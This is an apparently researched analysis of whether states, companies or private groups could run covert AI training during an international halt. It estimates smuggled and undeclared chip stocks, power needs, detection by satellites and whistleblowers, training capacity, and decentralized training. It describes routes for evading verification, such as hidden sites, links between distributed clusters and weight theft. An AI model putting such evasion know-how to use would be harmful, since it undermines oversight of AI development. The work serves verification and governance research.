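A private group would pay about $250 million for 10,000 H100e at official prices and $500 million on the grey market. Most private groups couldn't afford that, but a rich company could. CNAS (2025) found that listings for smuggled servers on Chinese marketplaces offered about 1,200 GPUs each on average. If the listings were genuine, a buyer of H100s would have to buy everything offered in about eight of them. At 200 to 300 chips per order, it would need 33 to 50 orders.

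Buying on this scale attracts attention. The appliance maker's order was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia's staff, and the group would need more than four times as many chips. The Aperia entry on Epoch AI's list covers about 10,000 H100s. Somebody may therefore have moved that many, but investigators found out. A business that bought its chips legally before the halt is a more plausible holder. The trading firm Jane Street, for example, openly owns 4,032 Blackwell chips, which equal about 10,000 H100e if they are as fast as B200s.

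**A company with 100,000 H100e unknown to its government** would have spent $2.5 billion at official prices or $5 billion on the grey market. The closest known candidate is Megaspeed, whose missing chips equal about 111,000 H100e. But nobody has shown that Megaspeed diverted them, let alone that one user has them all. Reporters also noticed that the chips were missing.

A company that gathered 100,000 H100e from smuggled chips would need about 8% of the middle estimate for all smuggled chips at the end of 2026. Its lenders, auditors and electricity supplier would each see part of the project. A large company could plausibly own that many chips, but it is much less plausible that it could do so without its government knowing. Hiding them would be more plausible if the company underreported a huge legal stock. Google has 5 million H100e, so omitting 100,000 would be an error of 2%. However,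 those chips would probably be in buildings that inspectors already knew about, so a thorough count could find them.

**Very few states could gather and run 500,000 H100e.** Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States, which leaves about 18% for all countries other than the United States and China. That 18% was about 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, so 500,000 would have exceeded the stock of most countries.

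A stock of 500,000 H100e would have been about 3.5% of the chips in the United States. In China it would have been a quarter of the national stock at the end of 2025, or an eighth in September 2026. China could reach 500,000 H100e by withholding domestic chips only if its output and the undeclared share were both near the top of their ranges. Otherwise it would have to take over a large share of the smuggled chips, about 42% if it used no others. If their owners had 1,000 H100e each, that would mean taking working hardware from 500 businesses.

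*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, also gives China's hidden project 500,000 H100e, but the deal there comes in 2029, when that would be only 0.25% of the world stock, compared with about 1.25% in September 2026. A state project of this size is therefore harder to assemble today than in the scenario, although the records that would expose it are also worse today.

According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the plan claims that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. If that is right, all the smaller sites in the world together had about 400,000 H100e in September 2026. To collect 500,000, a state would therefore have to leave at least one large data centre undeclared or take chips out of one. The plan's claim is compatible with a smuggled share of 3%, because many smuggled chips may also be in large data centres.

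### How much power the cases need

To train a model, an actor needs electricity and cooling as well as chips. xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. An H100 itself draws at most 0.7 kilowatts. The rest goes to other parts of the servers, the network and cooling.

At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the private group would need 15 megawatts, the company 150 and the state 750. An actor with less power could run only some of its chips. A company with 100,000 H100s but only 60 megawatts, for example, could run 40,000 of them.

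Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing. By the figures cited earlier, Nvidia's B100 does five times the work of an A100 for twice the power. That makes it equal to about 1.6 H100s at 0.8 kilowatts. It therefore uses 0.5 kilowatts per H100e, compared with 0.7 for the H100. If power for the rest of the site fell in proportion, the whole site would need about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e.

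Chinese chips need more power per H100e. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Ascend 910B and 910C chips has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e before cooling. Epoch AI expects the site to have 141,000 H100e and 351 megawatts by early 2028, which would raise the figure to 2.5 kilowatts per H100e.

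| Type of chip | Power per H100e | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B100 | 1.1 kW | 11 MW | 110 MW | 550 MW |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.5 kW | 15 MW | 150 MW | 750 MW |
| Huawei Ascend (without cooling) | 2.1 kW | 21 MW | 210 MW | 1,050 MW |
| Nvidia A100 | 2.7 kW | 27 MW | 270 MW | 1,350 MW |

The chips with the weakest foreign records are therefore among the most conspicuous to run. A Chinese state project that used only Ascends would need about six times Horinger's present computing power. Horinger's estimated capital cost is $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100e, and at that rate the project would cost about $40 billion. By comparison, 500,000 H100s would cost $12.5 billion at official prices, excluding buildings and power equipment.

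Power matters much less for the private group than for the state. The group's 15 megawatts is a moderate load for a commercial data centre, so its electricity use alone would not make it stand out. The state's 750 megawatts would take most of the output of a large power station.

### How undeclared sites come to light

Epoch AI's work on Horinger shows how analysts estimate a data centre's computing power from outside. They identify the cooling equipment in satellite images and use a model to convert its size into the electrical power the computers can use. They divide this by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI also used company disclosures and information about which chips were available.

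The last step can introduce a large error if the chip type is unknown. A site with 170 megawatts would have 81,000 H100e if it used Ascends, but at least 155,000 if it used B100s. The images also don't show whether the machines are running or what they are computing.

Analysts also often rely on the owner's statements. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an entry in Epoch AI's map in which the analysts noted that a site's turbines looked connected and that little construction remained around them. They concluded that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were operating there, partly because of earlier posts by Elon Musk. The operator of a secret site would be unlikely to publish such statements.

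In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered. Most of the other 85% was presumably in sites that nobody was trying to hide. Some were too small for the map, which focused on the largest data centres, and 404 Media notes that not all construction records are public. A site's absence from the map is therefore no evidence that it doesn't exist.

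In a halt, owners would have to declare their sites, so inspectors, unlike Epoch AI, could rule those out and investigate any other building that looked like a large data centre. This should work better for finding sites run by the state or the company than those run by the private group, because large sites are rarer and need more new equipment. The search would not be conclusive, since ordinary data centres and factories can also use a lot of power.

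There is little evidence on how well satellites would find an unknown site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found no public baseline assessment of what such images can and cannot show. It examines two data centres, Khazna's in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus. Both locations were known from the start, so the study tests how well analysts can follow a site, not whether they can discover one.

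Several other kinds of evidence would help:

- Construction leaves planning records, contractors and deliveries, and a large site needs a grid connection or its own generators.
- Purchases of transformers, cooling equipment and network switches can reveal a project even if its chips came from an old stockpile.
- Staff have to install the machines, replace failed parts and run the training, and each of them could report it.
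- Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, break into computers and recruit informants.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Inspectors could start using these three soon, because they need no new technology. The scheme uses satellite images and public information only as supplements, because they are less robust.

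Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective all three layers would be. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie. Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more optimistic. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, citing the strong record of both in other areas.

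A simple calculation shows why loyalty matters so much:

chance that nobody talks = (1 − yearly chance that one person talks)^(number of people × years)

If 500 people know about a project and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it in any year, the chance that nobody talks for three years is about 22%. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, it is about 86%. It is also about 86% if only 50 people know and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance. These numbers are invented, and real decisions to talk are not independent, since one arrest could frighten everyone else. Still, the calculation suggests that whistleblowers are a greater threat to a large state project than to a small private one, unless the state can make its staff much more loyal or afraid.

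Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to relying mainly on finding data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow and partly because secret data centres may be hard to detect. Advances in distributed training also make the size of a site a less reliable guide to the size of a training run. They warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor relatively small data centres. But using several sites would also give investigators more leases, staff and network traffic to find.

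This preference is reasonable for chips made after tracking begins. It is less helpful for the existing untracked chips because their trail is already lost, so the verifier has little choice but to search for the sites as well.

### Would a state project stay hidden?

Opinions on this differ widely. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant put the chance that espionage would uncover a secret project at over 70%, assuming governments had already dismantled the factories that make AI chips. He expected discovery to lead to the project being bombed, and thought that prospect would deter both the United States and China from trying.

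The 70% is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it. In the example of 500 people and three years, whistleblowers alone would produce that figure if each person had about a 1 in 1,250 chance of talking per year. That rate may be realistic, but nobody has measured it for a project like this.

Another participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion argued that if both governments had learned of an extremely efficient method for building superintelligence, each could run powerful AI systems without the other knowing. A project using such a method might need far fewer chips, and therefore less power and fewer staff. The two views may be compatible, because an intelligence agency that would be likely to find 500,000 H100e could still be unlikely to find 5,000.

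One of the plan's authors thought that a secret project with 500,000 H100e would very likely be detected eventually, though he was more confident of detection with better technology. He expected lie detectors and new monitoring methods to settle the question by 2040, which would be too late for a strict halt in the next few years. Even the private group's 10,000 H100e could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in little more than a day, so inspectors would have to find the site before training started.

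Part of the disagreement is about what counts as discovery. In estimating how many chips China could divert, the AI Futures Project assumes only that the United States lacks unambiguous evidence of a violation. American officials could strongly suspect a project, and even know roughly where it was, without having such evidence. Baker and colleagues note that other countries would find it hard to verify information from national intelligence agencies. An agency might also refuse to share its evidence to avoid exposing an informant.

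Inspectors could still act on a suspicion by asking to visit the site. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that nuclear inspectors already presume that a refusal indicates a violation. The verifier would then need enough evidence to justify a visit, much less than it would need to prove that secret training had taken place.

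## Converting chips into training capacity

The amount of training that a stock of chips can support is the product of four numbers:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds of running

An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a year has about 31.6 million seconds. If training achieves 40% of the peak, one H100 does about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The private group's 10,000 H100e from the previous section would do 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year, the company's 100,000 would do 1.3 × 10^27, and the state's 500,000 would do 6.3 × 10^27. All three could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP within three days.

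Sixteen H100s, the largest set that the draft exempts, would need about five years to reach the same limit. The earlier estimate of two years assumed 8-bit numbers at half the peak speed, which is 2.5 times as fast. A commercial developer would choose a shorter run in either case, since Epoch AI gives economic reasons to think that runs should last no more than about nine months. While chips and methods keep improving, a developer who starts later can overtake one who started earlier. A halt would slow those improvements, so the owner of a small hidden cluster would lose less by starting a run that takes years.

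### Utilisation, number format and downtime

Chips don't sustain their peak speed during training, because they have to wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta runs at 30% of its 8-bit peak, which gives 3 × 10^20 FLOP a second. Reaching that speed would take about 500,000 H100e, but the same article puts the largest data centres of the time at about 300,000, which would reach only 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP a second.

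The number format matters as much as utilisation. An H100 running at 30% of its 8-bit peak is 50% faster than one running at 40% of its 16-bit peak. The older A100 lacks the 8-bit format, so it would gain nothing. Blackwell chips can do 4-bit arithmetic at about twice their 8-bit speed, but a developer would have to keep a large training run accurate at that precision.

Downtime tends to grow with the size of the cluster. At the rate of GPU and memory faults in Meta's Llama run, a single run on 100,000 H100s would be interrupted about once an hour, and one on 500,000 every 12 minutes. If each interruption stopped the whole run for ten minutes, the company, with 100,000 chips, would lose about 15% of its time, and the state, with 500,000, would lose nearly half. The state would therefore have to divide its chips among several runs or arrange the training so that one failed server didn't stop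 the others.

The table shows how much each case could do in a year under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 20% utilisation | 6.3 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^27 |
| 16-bit, 40%, idle a fifth of the time | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 5.0 × 10^27 |
| 16-bit, 40% | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 6.3 × 10^27 |
| 8-bit, 30% | 1.9 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 9.5 × 10^27 |
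| 8-bit, 50% | 3.2 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^28 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of five, about the same as the uncertainty in the number of untracked chips. This difference hardly matters for a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP, which the private group would reach in six days even at the slowest rate. The assumptions matter much more for judging whether an actor could match a leading model.

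### Comparison with known training runs

DeepSeek and Meta have reported how much computation they used to train some of their models, but the figures for most leading models are outside estimates. Rahman (2026) quotes both kinds in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, including Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

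The next table gives the time each case would need to perform the same number of operations, using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation.

| Training run | FLOP | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10 days | 23 hours | 5 hours |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2 months | 6 days | 1 day |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 110 days | 11 days | 2 days |
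| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 6 months | 19 days | 4 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 4 years | 5 months | 1 month |

The private group could match GPT-4's training computation in two months, but would need about four years to match Grok 4's. Under the assumptions in the previous table, the Grok 4 estimate ranges from 1.6 to 8 years. A company with 100,000 H100e could match Grok 4's training computation in five months, well within the normal length of a training run.

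No developer seems to have published the total training computation for a leading 2026 model. An unofficial estimate on an online forum gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Epoch AI, the computation used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Continuing that trend from Grok 4, released in July 2025, gives a higher figure of 2 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP for a model released a year later. The company would need about 1.6 to 2.4 years for a run of that size, and the state about four to six months.

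A year of the private group's computing would still produce a large model by recent standards. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI projected that about 30 such models would exist by the start of 2027.

### What a final training run leaves out

Matching a model's FLOP total is much easier than matching its developer's computing capacity. The total usually covers only the run that produced the finished model, while developers use most of their chips mostly for other work.

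A developer may use only a small part of its computing capacity to train a given model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 384,000 H100e at the end of 2024, based on the electrical power it disclosed, or 506,000, based on its spending on cloud computing. At 40% utilisation, 384,000 H100e could have done all of GPT-5's estimated training computation in five days. The rest of the year's computing went to customers, experiments and other models, though OpenAI hasn't published the breakdown.

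Experiments take up a lot of this computing because a mistake in a large run wastes a lot of chip time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that developers need to be sure of their algorithms before they commit to a long run. If a GPT-4-sized run failed halfway, the private group would lose a month of computing on all its chips.

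By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI used nearly eight times as much computation for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Yet testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Transformer reports a suspicion that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. A covert project with enough chips but little experience could have the same problem.

Modern models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes longer than the number of operations would suggest, because the chips spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way on a scattered network of machines. According to Epoch AI, generating the attempts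 used four times as much computing as updating the model. A project would therefore get less reinforcement learning from its chips than the 40% figure suggests.

Training data could also run short. Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A common rule of thumb, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. Together they give a rough estimate of the best model size and the data it needs:

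FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens, with tokens = 20 × parameters

If the private group spent a year's computing on one model, it would need about 20 trillion tokens of training data. The company would need 65 trillion and the state about 145 trillion, ten times what DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. The state could repeat data, buy more, or generate it with other models, though generating it would use some of the state's computing. It could instead train several smaller models.

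Unlike a company, a covert project would have no customers to serve, so a state project with 500,000 H100e could devote all of them to research and training. That would probably give it more computing for that purpose than OpenAI had at the end of 2024. The company's 100,000 H100e would be about half of the 209,000 that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic used at that time. OpenAI and Anthropic had both grown several times larger by the end of 2025. They also had large teams of experienced researchers, while a secret project has to keep its staff small to reduce the risk of a leak.

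### How better algorithms lower the requirement

The comparisons above assume the same methods as the original developers used. Better algorithms would reduce the number of operations needed for an equally good model:

FLOP needed after some years = original FLOP ÷ (yearly improvement)^years

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that software improves threefold a year. A commenter on *AI 2040* expected it to improve 100-fold to 1,000-fold in a decade, or about 1.6-fold to twofold a year. Astral Codex Ten gives a much faster rate, with the price of using AI falling 98% a year per token. That figure covers running models rather than training them, and it also reflects cheaper chips, so it would greatly exaggerate how much better software would help a covert training run.

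The table shows how long 10,000 H100e would need to match Grok 4 at each of the other rates. The years are counted from Grok 4's release.

| Yearly improvement | With Grok 4's methods | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (100-fold a decade) | 4 years | 1 year | 5 months |
| Twofold (1,000-fold a decade) | 4 years | 6 months | 7 weeks |
| Threefold | 4 years | 8 weeks | 6 days |

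At any of these rates, by 2030 the private group could match Grok 4 within half a year. But the rates come from a period when companies were spending heavily on research and could test ideas on ever larger clusters. A halt that stopped this work would probably slow the improvement, but nobody has measured by how much. Larsen lists the effect of banning large experiments as a question that needs more research.

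In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant claimed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on the scale of computing. This could mean that researchers need large clusters to discover new methods. A halt would then slow discovery, but a covert project could still copy whatever others published. The claim could also mean that the methods only help very large runs, so a small project would gain little from copying them. If the second meaning is correct, the table is much too pessimistic for the verifier. Larsen suggests that governments could encourage research into methods that only help very large runs, since these methods would help only the legal projects.

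### Training on scattered hardware

Home internet connections are far too slow for ordinary training, in which the chips combine their results after every batch of data. Epoch AI calculates that training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size over connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits a second would take about 5,000 years, because the run would need 235,000 updates and each would take eight days to transmit.

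Low-communication training reduces the delay by having sites exchange results less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for many steps. The sites then send one another a summary of how their copies have changed, average the changes and continue from the same updated model. DeepMind's researchers found that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Developers can also compress the summary by sending only the largest changes and rounding them to a few bits.

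The best-documented large example is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Participants trained it over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens and received rewards for contributing their chips (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). At six operations per parameter per token, this comes to about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. In each round, up to 20 participants, each with at least eight B200 chips, trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged results for about 70 seconds. Compression made the exchanges more than 146 times smaller.

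The model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Lidin and colleagues report that it scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2, but that it scored lower than Llama 2 on several tests of common sense. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two models were trained on different data and Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much, but the result does show that slow connections no longer prevent training at this size.

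The developers report a compute utilisation of 94.5%, but this is the share of time the chips spent computing, not the share of peak speed they reached. Their other figures allow a rough estimate of the share of peak speed. Each participant processed about 12 million tokens per round, which takes 5 × 10^18 FLOP. Spread over 20 minutes and eight B200s, that is about a fifth of the chips' 16-bit peak. Using 94.5% in the capacity formula would therefore overestimate the amount of training by a factor of more than four.

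Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4 and about half of the MIRI draft's limit. The private group could have done the same work in a day and a half. In December 2025, during the run, Epoch AI put the network's speed at 9 × 10^17 FLOP a second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. That figure is close to the 8-bit peak of the network's chips. The batch size implies a speed of about 8.5 × 10^16 FLOP a second, about 3,500 times slower than a frontier data centre.

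Training capacity grows more slowly than the number of sites, because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase reduced effective computation by the same factor, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model. Nobody has tested training on that many sites.

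Scattered training has nevertheless grown quickly. Epoch AI finds that the largest scattered runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, four times the growth rate at the frontier. At those rates they would catch up with frontier runs in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that developers could gather enough chips for that this decade. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, is the largest volunteer computing project and peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP a second. About 6,000 H100s would match that speed at 40% utilisation.

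A halt would stop the frontier from advancing, so decentralized runs would have less catching up to do. But the open networks behind this growth would be hard to use for covert training. Covenant-72B relied on a public blockchain, at least 70 participants and files visible to everyone on the network. Each participant also had enough chips that the MIRI draft would require registration. Still, Rahman concludes from a simulation that networks of clusters too small to require registration could exceed the draft's training limit, so the verifier would also need safeguards such as chip tracking and whistleblowing.

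A company or government could also link a few large sites of its own. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this separately from community training over the internet, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the example of a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. A state project would find this more useful than thousands of tiny sites, because it would lose less efficiency and could control access to each building. Each site would still be large enough for inspectors to look for.

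### How fast a covert project could progress

The AI Futures Project expects a hidden project to advance slowly even with 500,000 H100e. In the branch of *AI 2040* where China cheats, the hidden project doesn't build superintelligence until about 2044, whereas the plan expects an unrestricted race to produce it around 2031. One of the plan's authors told a reader puzzled by the slow pace that computing power drives progress, and that the hidden project would have very little of it compared with the roughly 100 million H100e that open projects use for research.

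Larsen gives the team's estimate of this effect. With a tenth of the computing power, AI research at the stage when AI systems do much of the work would go about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, the slowdown would be:

slowdown = 6^(log10 of the ratio of computing power)

The open projects together would have 200 times as much computing power as the hidden one, so the hidden one would advance about 60 times more slowly, with a range of 18 to 120. That exaggerates the difference, because many companies would share the open total. If ten companies shared it equally, each would have 20 times as much as the hidden project and would advance about 10 times as fast, with a range of 5 to 15. This is roughly in line with the scenario, where the hidden project takes more than a decade to make the progress a race would make in about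 a year. But the calculation applies a judgement about a single tenfold cut in computing power to larger cuts, and Larsen says most of the team's uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

During a halt, it matters less that a covert project is slower than the open ones, because the open ones would have stopped. One of the plan's co-authors described a bad scenario in which, after ten years, governments had dismantled the chip supply chain but could not agree on how to restart AI development. By then, a covert project might have improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 and be a few years from automating AI research. With a 100-fold improvement, 500,000 H100e would be as useful for training as 50 million using the original methods. The co-author wasn't sure how likely this scenario was.

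The project might not have to make all those improvements itself. *AI 2040* requires companies to publish their research and acknowledges that hidden projects would read it. Larsen answers that algorithms can spread to a covert project but computing power can't, so the plan lets open projects add chips while restricting new algorithms. *AI 2040* also notes that some improvements are hard to copy, such as huge collections of reinforcement-learning exercises and software designed for particular hardware.

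A project could also save computing by stealing the parameters of an advanced model or by training its own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Larsen lists both as problems that need more work. The capacity formula is little help in assessing these routes, since the original developer has already done most of the training. With 10,000 H100e, a project would reach the MIRI draft's lower limit for further training of an existing model in about seven hours.

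Critics of the plan worry most about a new method that needs far less computing than today's. If someone published one, 500,000 H100e might be more than enough, and the size of the declared base would offer little protection. A defender of the plan replied that large jumps from methods that work with much less computing than the frontier uses have been rare. One critic thought that governments should also penalise researchers for sharing new methods. *AI 2040* rejects that in favour of openness, while the MIRI draft restricts the research itself.
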